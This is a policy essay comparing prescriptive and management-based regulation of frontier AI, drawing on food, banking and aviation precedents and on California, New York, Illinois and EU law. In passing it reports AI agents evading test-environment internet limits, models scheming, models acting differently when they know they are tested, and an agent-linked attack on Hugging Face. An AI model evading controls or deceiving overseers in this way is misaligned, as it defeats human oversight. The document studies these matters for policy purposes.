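Self-regulation seems to work better when the state backs it, but the state still has to choose between direct commands and baseline rules. Most research on this choice covers food, chemicals, banking and other older industries, and little of it compares the two approaches on the same risk.

### Technique, result or management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways to regulate a company. The regulator can prescribe a technique, such as a particular filter for a factory chimney. It can set a result, such as a limit on the chimney's smoke, and let the company decide how to meet it. Or it can regulate management, by requiring the company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them.

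Requiring a company to use a particular technique is a direct command, while requiring it to plan is a baseline rule. Requiring a result has features of both, because the state decides how much harm is acceptable and the company chooses the method.

Which of the three suits a problem depends on how alike the companies are and how easily the government can measure the result.

| | Companies are alike and their methods are stable | Companies differ or their methods change |
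|---|---|---|
| **Result is easy to measure** | Technique or result | Result |
| **Result is hard to measure** | Technique | Management |

If companies are alike, the government can find one good technique and require it of everyone. If it can measure the result cheaply, it can let each company find the cheapest way to achieve it. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when they differ and the result can't be measured cheaply.

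American meat plants were in that position in the 1990s. Government inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which could not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests were so slow that plants sometimes had to ship meat before the results arrived, and plants differed too much for one technique to suit them all. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture therefore told each plant to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point and keep records.

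One difficulty with this approach, which Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, is that officials who cannot prescribe a technique or measure a result will probably also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Three duties that developers might have

Developers are most alike in how they secure model weights. They store the weights on similar chips in similar data centres and can use the same basic protections, such as encryption and limits on outgoing data. It is harder to measure whether these protections work, because a skilled theft can go unnoticed. A regulator can hire experts to try to steal the weights, but a failed attempt rules out only the attacks they tried. It therefore makes sense for regulators to prescribe the basic protections, and each developer could plan for the threats particular to its own systems.

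Regulators can't safely test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so they need a substitute, such as whether people with access to the model perform a difficult laboratory task better than people with only a search engine. Requiring a certain result is feasible because every developer could face the same test, and government scientists know things about weapons that companies should not. Regulators would need to replace the test often because a benchmark can leak into a model's training data, as OpenAI feared when it tested Astra.

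The case for planning is strongest for preventing loss of control over a model. Developers' agents and training methods differ and change quickly, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. No agency could write a full list of techniques that would still be adequate in a year. Some narrow commands would still make sense, such as a deadline for reporting an escape from a test environment. A command to keep agents off the internet during tests is also easy to write, but in September 2026 an agent evaded such limits that OpenAI already had in place.

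So the sensible answer varies by duty, and a single law on frontier AI could reasonably use all three forms.

### What it costs to write a rule and to use it

Lawmakers also have to decide how much detail to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules, whose content is fixed before people act, with standards, whose content an official or judge fixes afterwards. For example, a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

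A rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. It is usually easier to use, because drivers, police and judges don't each have to decide what was reasonable.

Suppose that a detailed rule costs 100 to write and 2 each time someone uses it, while an open standard costs 10 to write and 12 per use. After n uses, they cost the same when

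100 + 2n = 10 + 12n

which gives n = 9.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the detailed rule | Total cost of the open standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 22 |
| 5 | 110 | 70 |
| 9 | 118 | 118 |
| 20 | 140 | 250 |
| 60 | 220 | 730 |

This calculation depends on the number of uses, so having few frontier AI developers doesn't by itself favour open standards. If developers submitted 60 models a year, as in the example of the NSA's workload, and each needed one safety check, the detailed rule would be much cheaper than an open standard. If ten developers each filed only one report a year, there would be ten uses, and the two would cost almost the same.

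Rules on AI also go out of date, and each new version costs another 100 to write. It saves 10 per use, so it pays for itself after about ten uses. That takes two months at 60 uses a year but a year at ten uses a year, so a rule used that rarely loses money if it lasts only six months.

This still understates the problem, because lawmakers do not replace a rule on the day it becomes obsolete. Suppose each use of an outdated rule does harm worth 20, for instance because a developer runs a useless test instead of a good one. If the rule is out of date half the time, its average cost per use is 2 + (0.5 × 20) = 12. The standard also costs 12 per use, so further use would never make up for the extra cost of writing the rule.

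Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule than with an open standard, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. Large developers can pay lawyers to interpret a standard, but the lawyers may have little guidance, because with few developers there will be few decided cases. A court might not clarify what a duty to take "reasonable care" of model weights requires until after somebody has stolen them.

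Regulators can pair a general duty with detailed guidance. The FDA, for example, requires fish processors to plan for hazards and publishes detailed guidance on what an acceptable plan looks like. A processor can use another method if it shows that it is equally safe. Officials can update guidance more easily than a law, although companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory.

Baseline rules can be vague or detailed. Massachusetts asks companies only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from startup to emergency shutdown. Both rules let the company decide what to do, but an inspector can check compliance with the federal rule much more easily.

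### What developers know and whether they will act on it

The best argument for baseline rules is that companies know more than officials about their own operations. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company can usually find cheaper ways to prevent harm than the government can. Plant managers know which machine tends to fail and how a new process has changed the risks. AI developers know how they trained a model, what it did in early tests, and which safeguards slow it down too much for customers to accept.

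The public benefits from this knowledge only if companies look for dangers and act on what they find. Coglianese and Lazer show how a badly designed law can discourage companies from looking. Suppose a company thinks a planning exercise has a 10% chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to the company. The exercise is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if the exercise costs less than that.

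Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. This lowers the exercise's average value to the company by $200,000, to a loss of $100,000, so the company would rather not do it. If the exercise itself costs another $50,000, the company will carry it out only if it expects to lose more than $150,000 by refusing.

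A law that only requires companies to act on what they discover can leave everyone knowing less, because it gives companies a reason not to look. For example, testing might show that a nearly finished model can help someone make a toxin. If the law lets the developer choose its own tests, the easiest response is to avoid tests that could reveal this. The law therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to test, and someone outside the company must be able to judge whether the tests were serious.

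The dangers that only a company's own experts would notice are the ones it can leave out of its safety plan with the least risk of being caught, because an outside inspector would not know to look for them. This is the main limit on the argument for relying on developers because they know more. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them design safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them alone decide how dangerous their models are.

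The information gap also has different causes in AI than in chemical safety. The federal planning rule that protects workers from chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, so no agency could know them all well. There are perhaps ten frontier AI developers, and the obstacles to understanding them are secrecy and the speed of change. The law can reduce secrecy, so the case for leaving decisions to developers should weaken as officials gain access and experience.

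### What planning laws have achieved

American food plants complied badly with their new planning duties. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half of its visits the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the duty began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

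Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. The prevalence of Salmonella in the meat that the department sampled fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Infections from seven major bacteria fell by a combined 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not control for other causes. The department set limits on Salmonella and E. coli at the same time, so the improvement may be due as much to those limits as to planning.

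The chemical industry's figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Its damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but much of that decade had passed before companies had to comply with either the 1992 rule protecting workers or the 1996 rule protecting the wider public.

Massachusetts trusted companies more than most did. Firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less and have a state-approved planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out, and the public cannot read it. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Waste costs money, so a plan that reduces it can pay for itself. Massachusetts reported that its companies' use of toxic chemicals fell 41% between 1990 and 1999, though emissions also fell unusually fast in several nearby states without such a law.

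Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared how plants' toxic releases changed in the fourteen states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals and in the states that did not. Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by more, but the difference disappeared after several years. Companies had probably found the cheap improvements by then, and a duty to keep planning did not make them pay for the expensive ones.

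*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also finds that pollution-prevention programmes, including the federal one that Congress created in 1990, affected toxic releases. But these studies rely on releases that companies report themselves. According to the same paper, closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. A company that expects a check may start reporting pollution it used to leave out.

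Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these strategies deserve more use but are not reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. The same caution seems right for AI, where developers are more likely to recover the cost of planning when it secures model weights than when it prevents biological misuse.

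### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking comes closest to a direct test of the two approaches. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear the first losses. Under the older, standardised method, regulators set the amount using fixed weights for broad types of loan. The international Basel II agreement introduced a newer method, which lets a bank use its own approved models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and requires more capital for riskier loans.

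A low risk estimate can free up a lot of money for a bank. For a €100 million loan to a company without a credit rating, a bank using the standard risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8% needs €8 million of capital. If its own model produces a risk weight of 50%, it needs only €4 million and can use the rest to support more lending.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted the new method in stages. They could therefore compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the standard method. In an earlier version of the work, they found that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. That is 50 to 100 more defaults per 10,000 loans than the banks had told their regulators to expect.

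Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so, which suggests that this was not just an honest forecasting mistake. They also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so their lending staff seem to have known about the risk that the models left out. Large banks gained from the new method at the expense of smaller ones.

The reform was meant to make banks safer by matching capital to risk more closely. Behn and colleagues report that credit risk in the banking system rose instead, and they recommend simpler, more transparent rules. In this case, crude risk weights set by officials worked better than the banks' sophisticated estimates, even though the banks knew far more about their borrowers.

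Banks understated their risk even though loans default often enough for supervisors to compare the banks' predictions with what happened. This should worry supporters of baseline rules for AI, because AI regulators have no comparable record for biological risk. A developer that rates its model as less dangerous also saves money, since it needs fewer safeguards and can release the model sooner.

Banking regulators have added a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital that does not depend on the bank's risk models. AI law could set a similar floor by requiring certain protections against theft and misuse for every model above some level of general capability, whatever its developer's own tests showed. The floor would sometimes burden developers of harmless models, but no developer could avoid it with optimistic test results.

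### Oil platforms and aircraft

Britain moved its offshore oil industry in the opposite direction after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988, killing 167 people. Night-shift workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised a system in which inspectors checked equipment against detailed regulations but paid too little attention to how the company managed safety.

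Operators now have to write a safety case for each installation that identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how they control each hazard. The regulator has to accept it before the installation can operate. A good safety case might have covered how shifts told each other about unfinished repairs, which a list of required equipment would miss.

It is hard to say how much safety cases helped. Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but such disasters are rare anyway. Other changes could also have helped. The government moved oversight from a department that promoted oil production to an independent safety regulator. Soon after the fire, it also ordered operators to fit emergency valves on pipelines, which was a direct command.

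A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A later review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and so missed serious hazards. AI developers could make the same mistake if they took a previous model's uneventful release as evidence that a more capable one is safe.

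Even detailed requirements can depend on what a company chooses to tell its regulator, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. American aviation law contains many technical commands, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees check much of the aircraft's compliance on its behalf. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, the company gave MCAS much greater control over the tail and let it act at lower speeds. Key officials at the agency did not fully understand the change.

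The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The company also had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor feature, because it had promised airlines that their pilots would not need costly simulator training for the new model.

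Delegation did not have to fail in this way. Aviation had relied on company engineers for decades while flying became much safer, and the agency could not have checked every part itself. But Boeing changed a system after the agency had assessed it, and nobody made sure that the agency reconsidered. A law on AI could require developers to tell their evaluators about any important change to a model or its safeguards, and forbid them to rely on earlier approval until the evaluators reply. That would be a direct command about sharing information, but it would leave engineering decisions to the developer.

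### When commands go out of date

Direct commands have also failed in the past. American pollution laws often required companies to install particular control equipment. A factory that had bought the required filter then had little reason to redesign its process to use fewer toxic chemicals. An AI law that required filters to block dangerous answers could cause the same problem, because developers might neglect ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during training.

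AI law already has a problem with rules becoming outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the rescinded American executive order of 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds are convenient because regulators can count operations before they know what a model can do. But Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that they depend on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs.

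Reasoning models weaken that assumption because they can also improve by using more computing power while they answer. Caputo thought larger training runs might be reaching their limits, which other researchers disputed at the time, but his point about the law does not depend on who was right. If two models can use the same computing power in training and still differ greatly in ability, a threshold based on training will misclassify some models. The European law does not rely on the threshold alone, since officials can update it and designate models that fall below it.

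Developers' own documents also become outdated. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Within about a year, testers reported signs of scheming in OpenAI's newer models. A company can correct such an omission much faster than a legislature can, but the same speed lets it abandon its commitments.

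### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that lawmakers start regulating frontier AI with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, while regulators closely supervise how developers interpret them. Governments would meanwhile urgently build up their expertise. As they learned what works, they would replace some of the principles with specific rules.

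The cost comparison supports this order. Suppose officials learn most of the answers during a few years of supervising developers, and can then write the detailed rule at a cost of 40 instead of 100. The rule would break even with the open standard after three uses instead of nine.

The proposal assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions should be checked separately for each risk. They are still reasonable for loss of control, but they fit the basic security of model weights poorly, because AI companies can borrow from decades of work on protecting other secrets. Lawmakers could start with specific rules for weight security and use principles elsewhere.

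Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, wants more precision sooner. He reports complaints that frameworks are too vague for outsiders to check. For example, one of OpenAI's early thresholds referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with certain weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached it. He proposes breaking each dangerous capability into smaller skills that a model must have first. Standards bodies would agree on a common list of these skills, and every framework would use it.

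A standard list of the skills a model needs before it can gain a dangerous capability would make frameworks easier to compare, and testers could warn of the danger before a model had the full capability. This works only if experts can identify those skills, and a model might gain the capability in a way they didn't expect. Standards bodies also tend to work by consensus, which is slow and gives developers a lot of influence. If a regulator could amend the list between formal revisions, the list would have less consensus behind it but would be easier to keep up to date.

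Caputo warns that overly detailed rules can become a trap as technology changes, but agrees that rules need some detail to mean anything. He and Pistillo disagree less than they seem to. A law can set the question that every developer must answer and leave the test to a document that officials revise every few months.

The harder problem is that governments may not do the learning that the sequence requires. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its authority, but most lacked the training to judge whether a plant's plan was any good and could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years. AI regulators would have far fewer plans to read, but a developer could replace its model several times before anyone finished assessing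 the first one.

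## What current law fixes and what it leaves to developers

California requires large AI developers to write a safety framework and follow it, but does not require any official to judge whether the framework is good enough. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union has stronger powers over developers, but it also lets them propose how much risk is acceptable.

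### Which companies California covers

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most duties fall only on large developers. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a laboratory with billions in investment and no sales could ignore these duties without being fined under that clause.

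Some early commentary assumed that no model had reached the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power used in initial training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. If its developer then spent another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply, because California counts later training too. This partly answers Caputo's objection to computing thresholds, although the count still leaves out the computing power a model uses while it answers.

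At least one model had probably crossed the threshold before Newsom signed the law. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Such estimates are rough because developers rarely publish the figures. OpenAI treats the law as applying to it and names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document the California statute requires.

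Efficient models are a bigger gap. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

### Ten headings and the choices under them

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

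1. Using national, international and industry standards.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying safeguards in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company.
5. Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report.
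7. Protecting unreleased model weights.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Making sure that staff carry out the framework.
10. Managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its oversight.

The legislature also defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

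This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. In its document for regulators, OpenAI uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The state therefore changed which harms the company has to consider, at least on paper.

The state did not decide how likely such a disaster must be before a developer has to act. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. One delays its model because it considers this risk intolerable, while the other considers it acceptable and releases. Both comply with SB 53 if they described their approach and followed it.

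The developer also chooses its tests, the scores that trigger a response, the safeguards, and how much outsiders see before release. A company must describe its use of third parties but can use them sparingly. New York's version requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects, which gives officials more reason to object to a vague answer but doesn't define a good one.

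### Publishing, reporting and paying

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The wording appears to allow a company to loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. However, the company would have to publish a report alongside the model summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed.

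Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The ban matters because much of the law requires companies to report what they do, and those reports would be of little use if companies could lie without penalty.

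The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These employees may be the only people who know that a company avoided a test that could have produced unwelcome results.

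A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model's weights and waited a year to use them, that clause would not require a report until someone was hurt or killed.

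Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reportable under this definition. It caused no known injuries, and nothing public suggests $1 billion in damage. The category most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities.

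They could also disagree about when OpenAI discovered it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June. If OpenAI discovered the incident only on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its agents, the deadline was 4 August. If the earlier activity was already a reportable incident, the deadline was 12 July, during the attack. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

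The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even if punishment were certain, a single fine would be too small to persuade a developer to keep the $30 million standard in the earlier example. Fines would exceed the cost of that standard only if the Attorney General proved more than 30 violations, and the statute does not specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or a new one every day. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably cost it more than the fine, through lost customers and private lawsuits.

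### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first release the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group claimed that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

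OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It considered the wording of its framework ambiguous, and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

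OpenAI had already given its interpretation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid its actions, but the same document contains the best evidence against the company. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the safeguards were compulsory, OpenAI had not fully met the requirement, by its own account.

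OpenAI was also more cautious about the model's cyber capability than about its autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this reliably. The US government's testers at CAISI had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Experts were using the model in those tests, so the result does not show that the model could pursue its own plan for that long, but it does make OpenAI's confidence harder to justify.

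A court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous rule that the defendant wrote. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. They are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, but has no such requirement for a company's framework.

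The accusation against OpenAI does not appear to have led to a public finding either way. Nolan describes it but mentions no formal complaint, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something that "some have claimed".

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and communicates honestly. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by rewriting one sentence in its plan before the release, without making the model any safer.

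Three months later, OpenAI published its separate framework for regulators. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. In the coalition's reading, the new document does not require OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level, and it makes seeking outside input optional. It also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, while the Preparedness Framework covers internal use as well.

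The difference matters because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it designates under the law. OpenAI can now break a stricter promise in its other document without automatically breaking Californian law, although a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal. A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that a company may be more willing to try new, demanding practices if failing at one doesn't lead to a lawsuit, but OpenAI now promises less in the document that carries penalties.

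### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophe match California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, negotiators dropped earlier provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

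The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. That period can start when a company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing an internal investigation.

The larger difference is that New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers share the cost. The office can also write regulations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York therefore has officials whose job is to learn about frontier AI, and it can update some details without passing another statute.

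A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to a business registration than a licence. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus anything else the office requires. It resembles Hadfield's proposed registry with most of the technical information left out, though the office might be able to ask for more. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

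Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

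Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with access to expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
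3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

In such an audit, the auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place for GPT-5.3-Codex and asked why it thought the others were unnecessary. But an annual audit could come months after a release, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. A company with undemanding thresholds and excellent paperwork could receive a better report than one that set itself a difficult standard and narrowly missed it.

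California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. This is close to Ball's safe harbour. Another California bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but would not require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no licensing system for auditors.

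OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The endorsement could mean that the laws are well designed, or that OpenAI can comply with them easily. Complying with all three is certainly easier than complying with three unrelated laws would be, because a company can meet most of their terms with one framework.

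### Europe's code and the developer's idea of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk above a computing threshold that is a tenth of the American states'. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure.

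The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a developer can show that it meets these duties. Independent experts drafted it with about a thousand participants, so it is closer to a negotiated network rule than any of the American statutes. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign, such as Meta in 2025, must find another way to show the European Commission that it complies.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, the signatory defines risk tiers, decides which risks are acceptable and adds a safety margin. It must not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable by these criteria. The Commission's AI Office can challenge the developer's definition of acceptable systemic risk.

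OpenAI's document shows how much this leaves to developers. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough, but the public version gives no maximum probability or expected number of casualties. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It has no developed tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and considers monitoring after release a better approach than testing beforehand. Although the Code could make OpenAI address manipulation, it could not supply a reliable way to measure it.

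The Code is more precise about incidents and outside evaluators. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for some other serious harms. The five-day deadline covers theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt, a case the American definitions leave out. Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

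The table compares the main terms. "State" means public authorities set the term, and "Developer" means the company does. In the European column, terms from the Code apply only to companies that sign it.

| Term | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, mostly from 2028 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | State: over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | State: as in California, for models developed or operating in New York | State: as in California | State: presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
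| Definition of catastrophe | State: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | State: same | State: same | State: defined in words, without a number |
| Framework contents | State: ten headings. Developer: the substance | State: same headings, "in detail". Developer: the substance | State: same headings. Developer: the substance | State: Code's commitments. Developer: tiers and most methods |
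| Disclosure | State: framework, changes and model reports | State: same, plus a disclosure statement | State: same, plus a disclosure statement and audit report | State: reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Incident reporting | State: 15 days | State: 72 hours | State: 72 hours | State: 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside checks | Developer | Developer | State: annual compliance audit | State: independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
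| Acceptable risk threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| Power to stop an unsafe model | Absent | Absent | Absent | State: the Commission can restrict or recall it |

The American states have mostly regulated what developers disclose and let them decide what is safe, which is a light form of management-based regulation. Europe has adopted a heavier form, in which officials can question a developer's plan and ultimately take its model off the market.

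### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have publicly penalised a frontier developer under these rules by early November 2026. This could mean that companies are complying, that officials are investigating privately, or that nobody is checking closely.

California's law had been in force for only ten months. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries of incidents. Readers will learn roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies reported them or whether any should have reported sooner.

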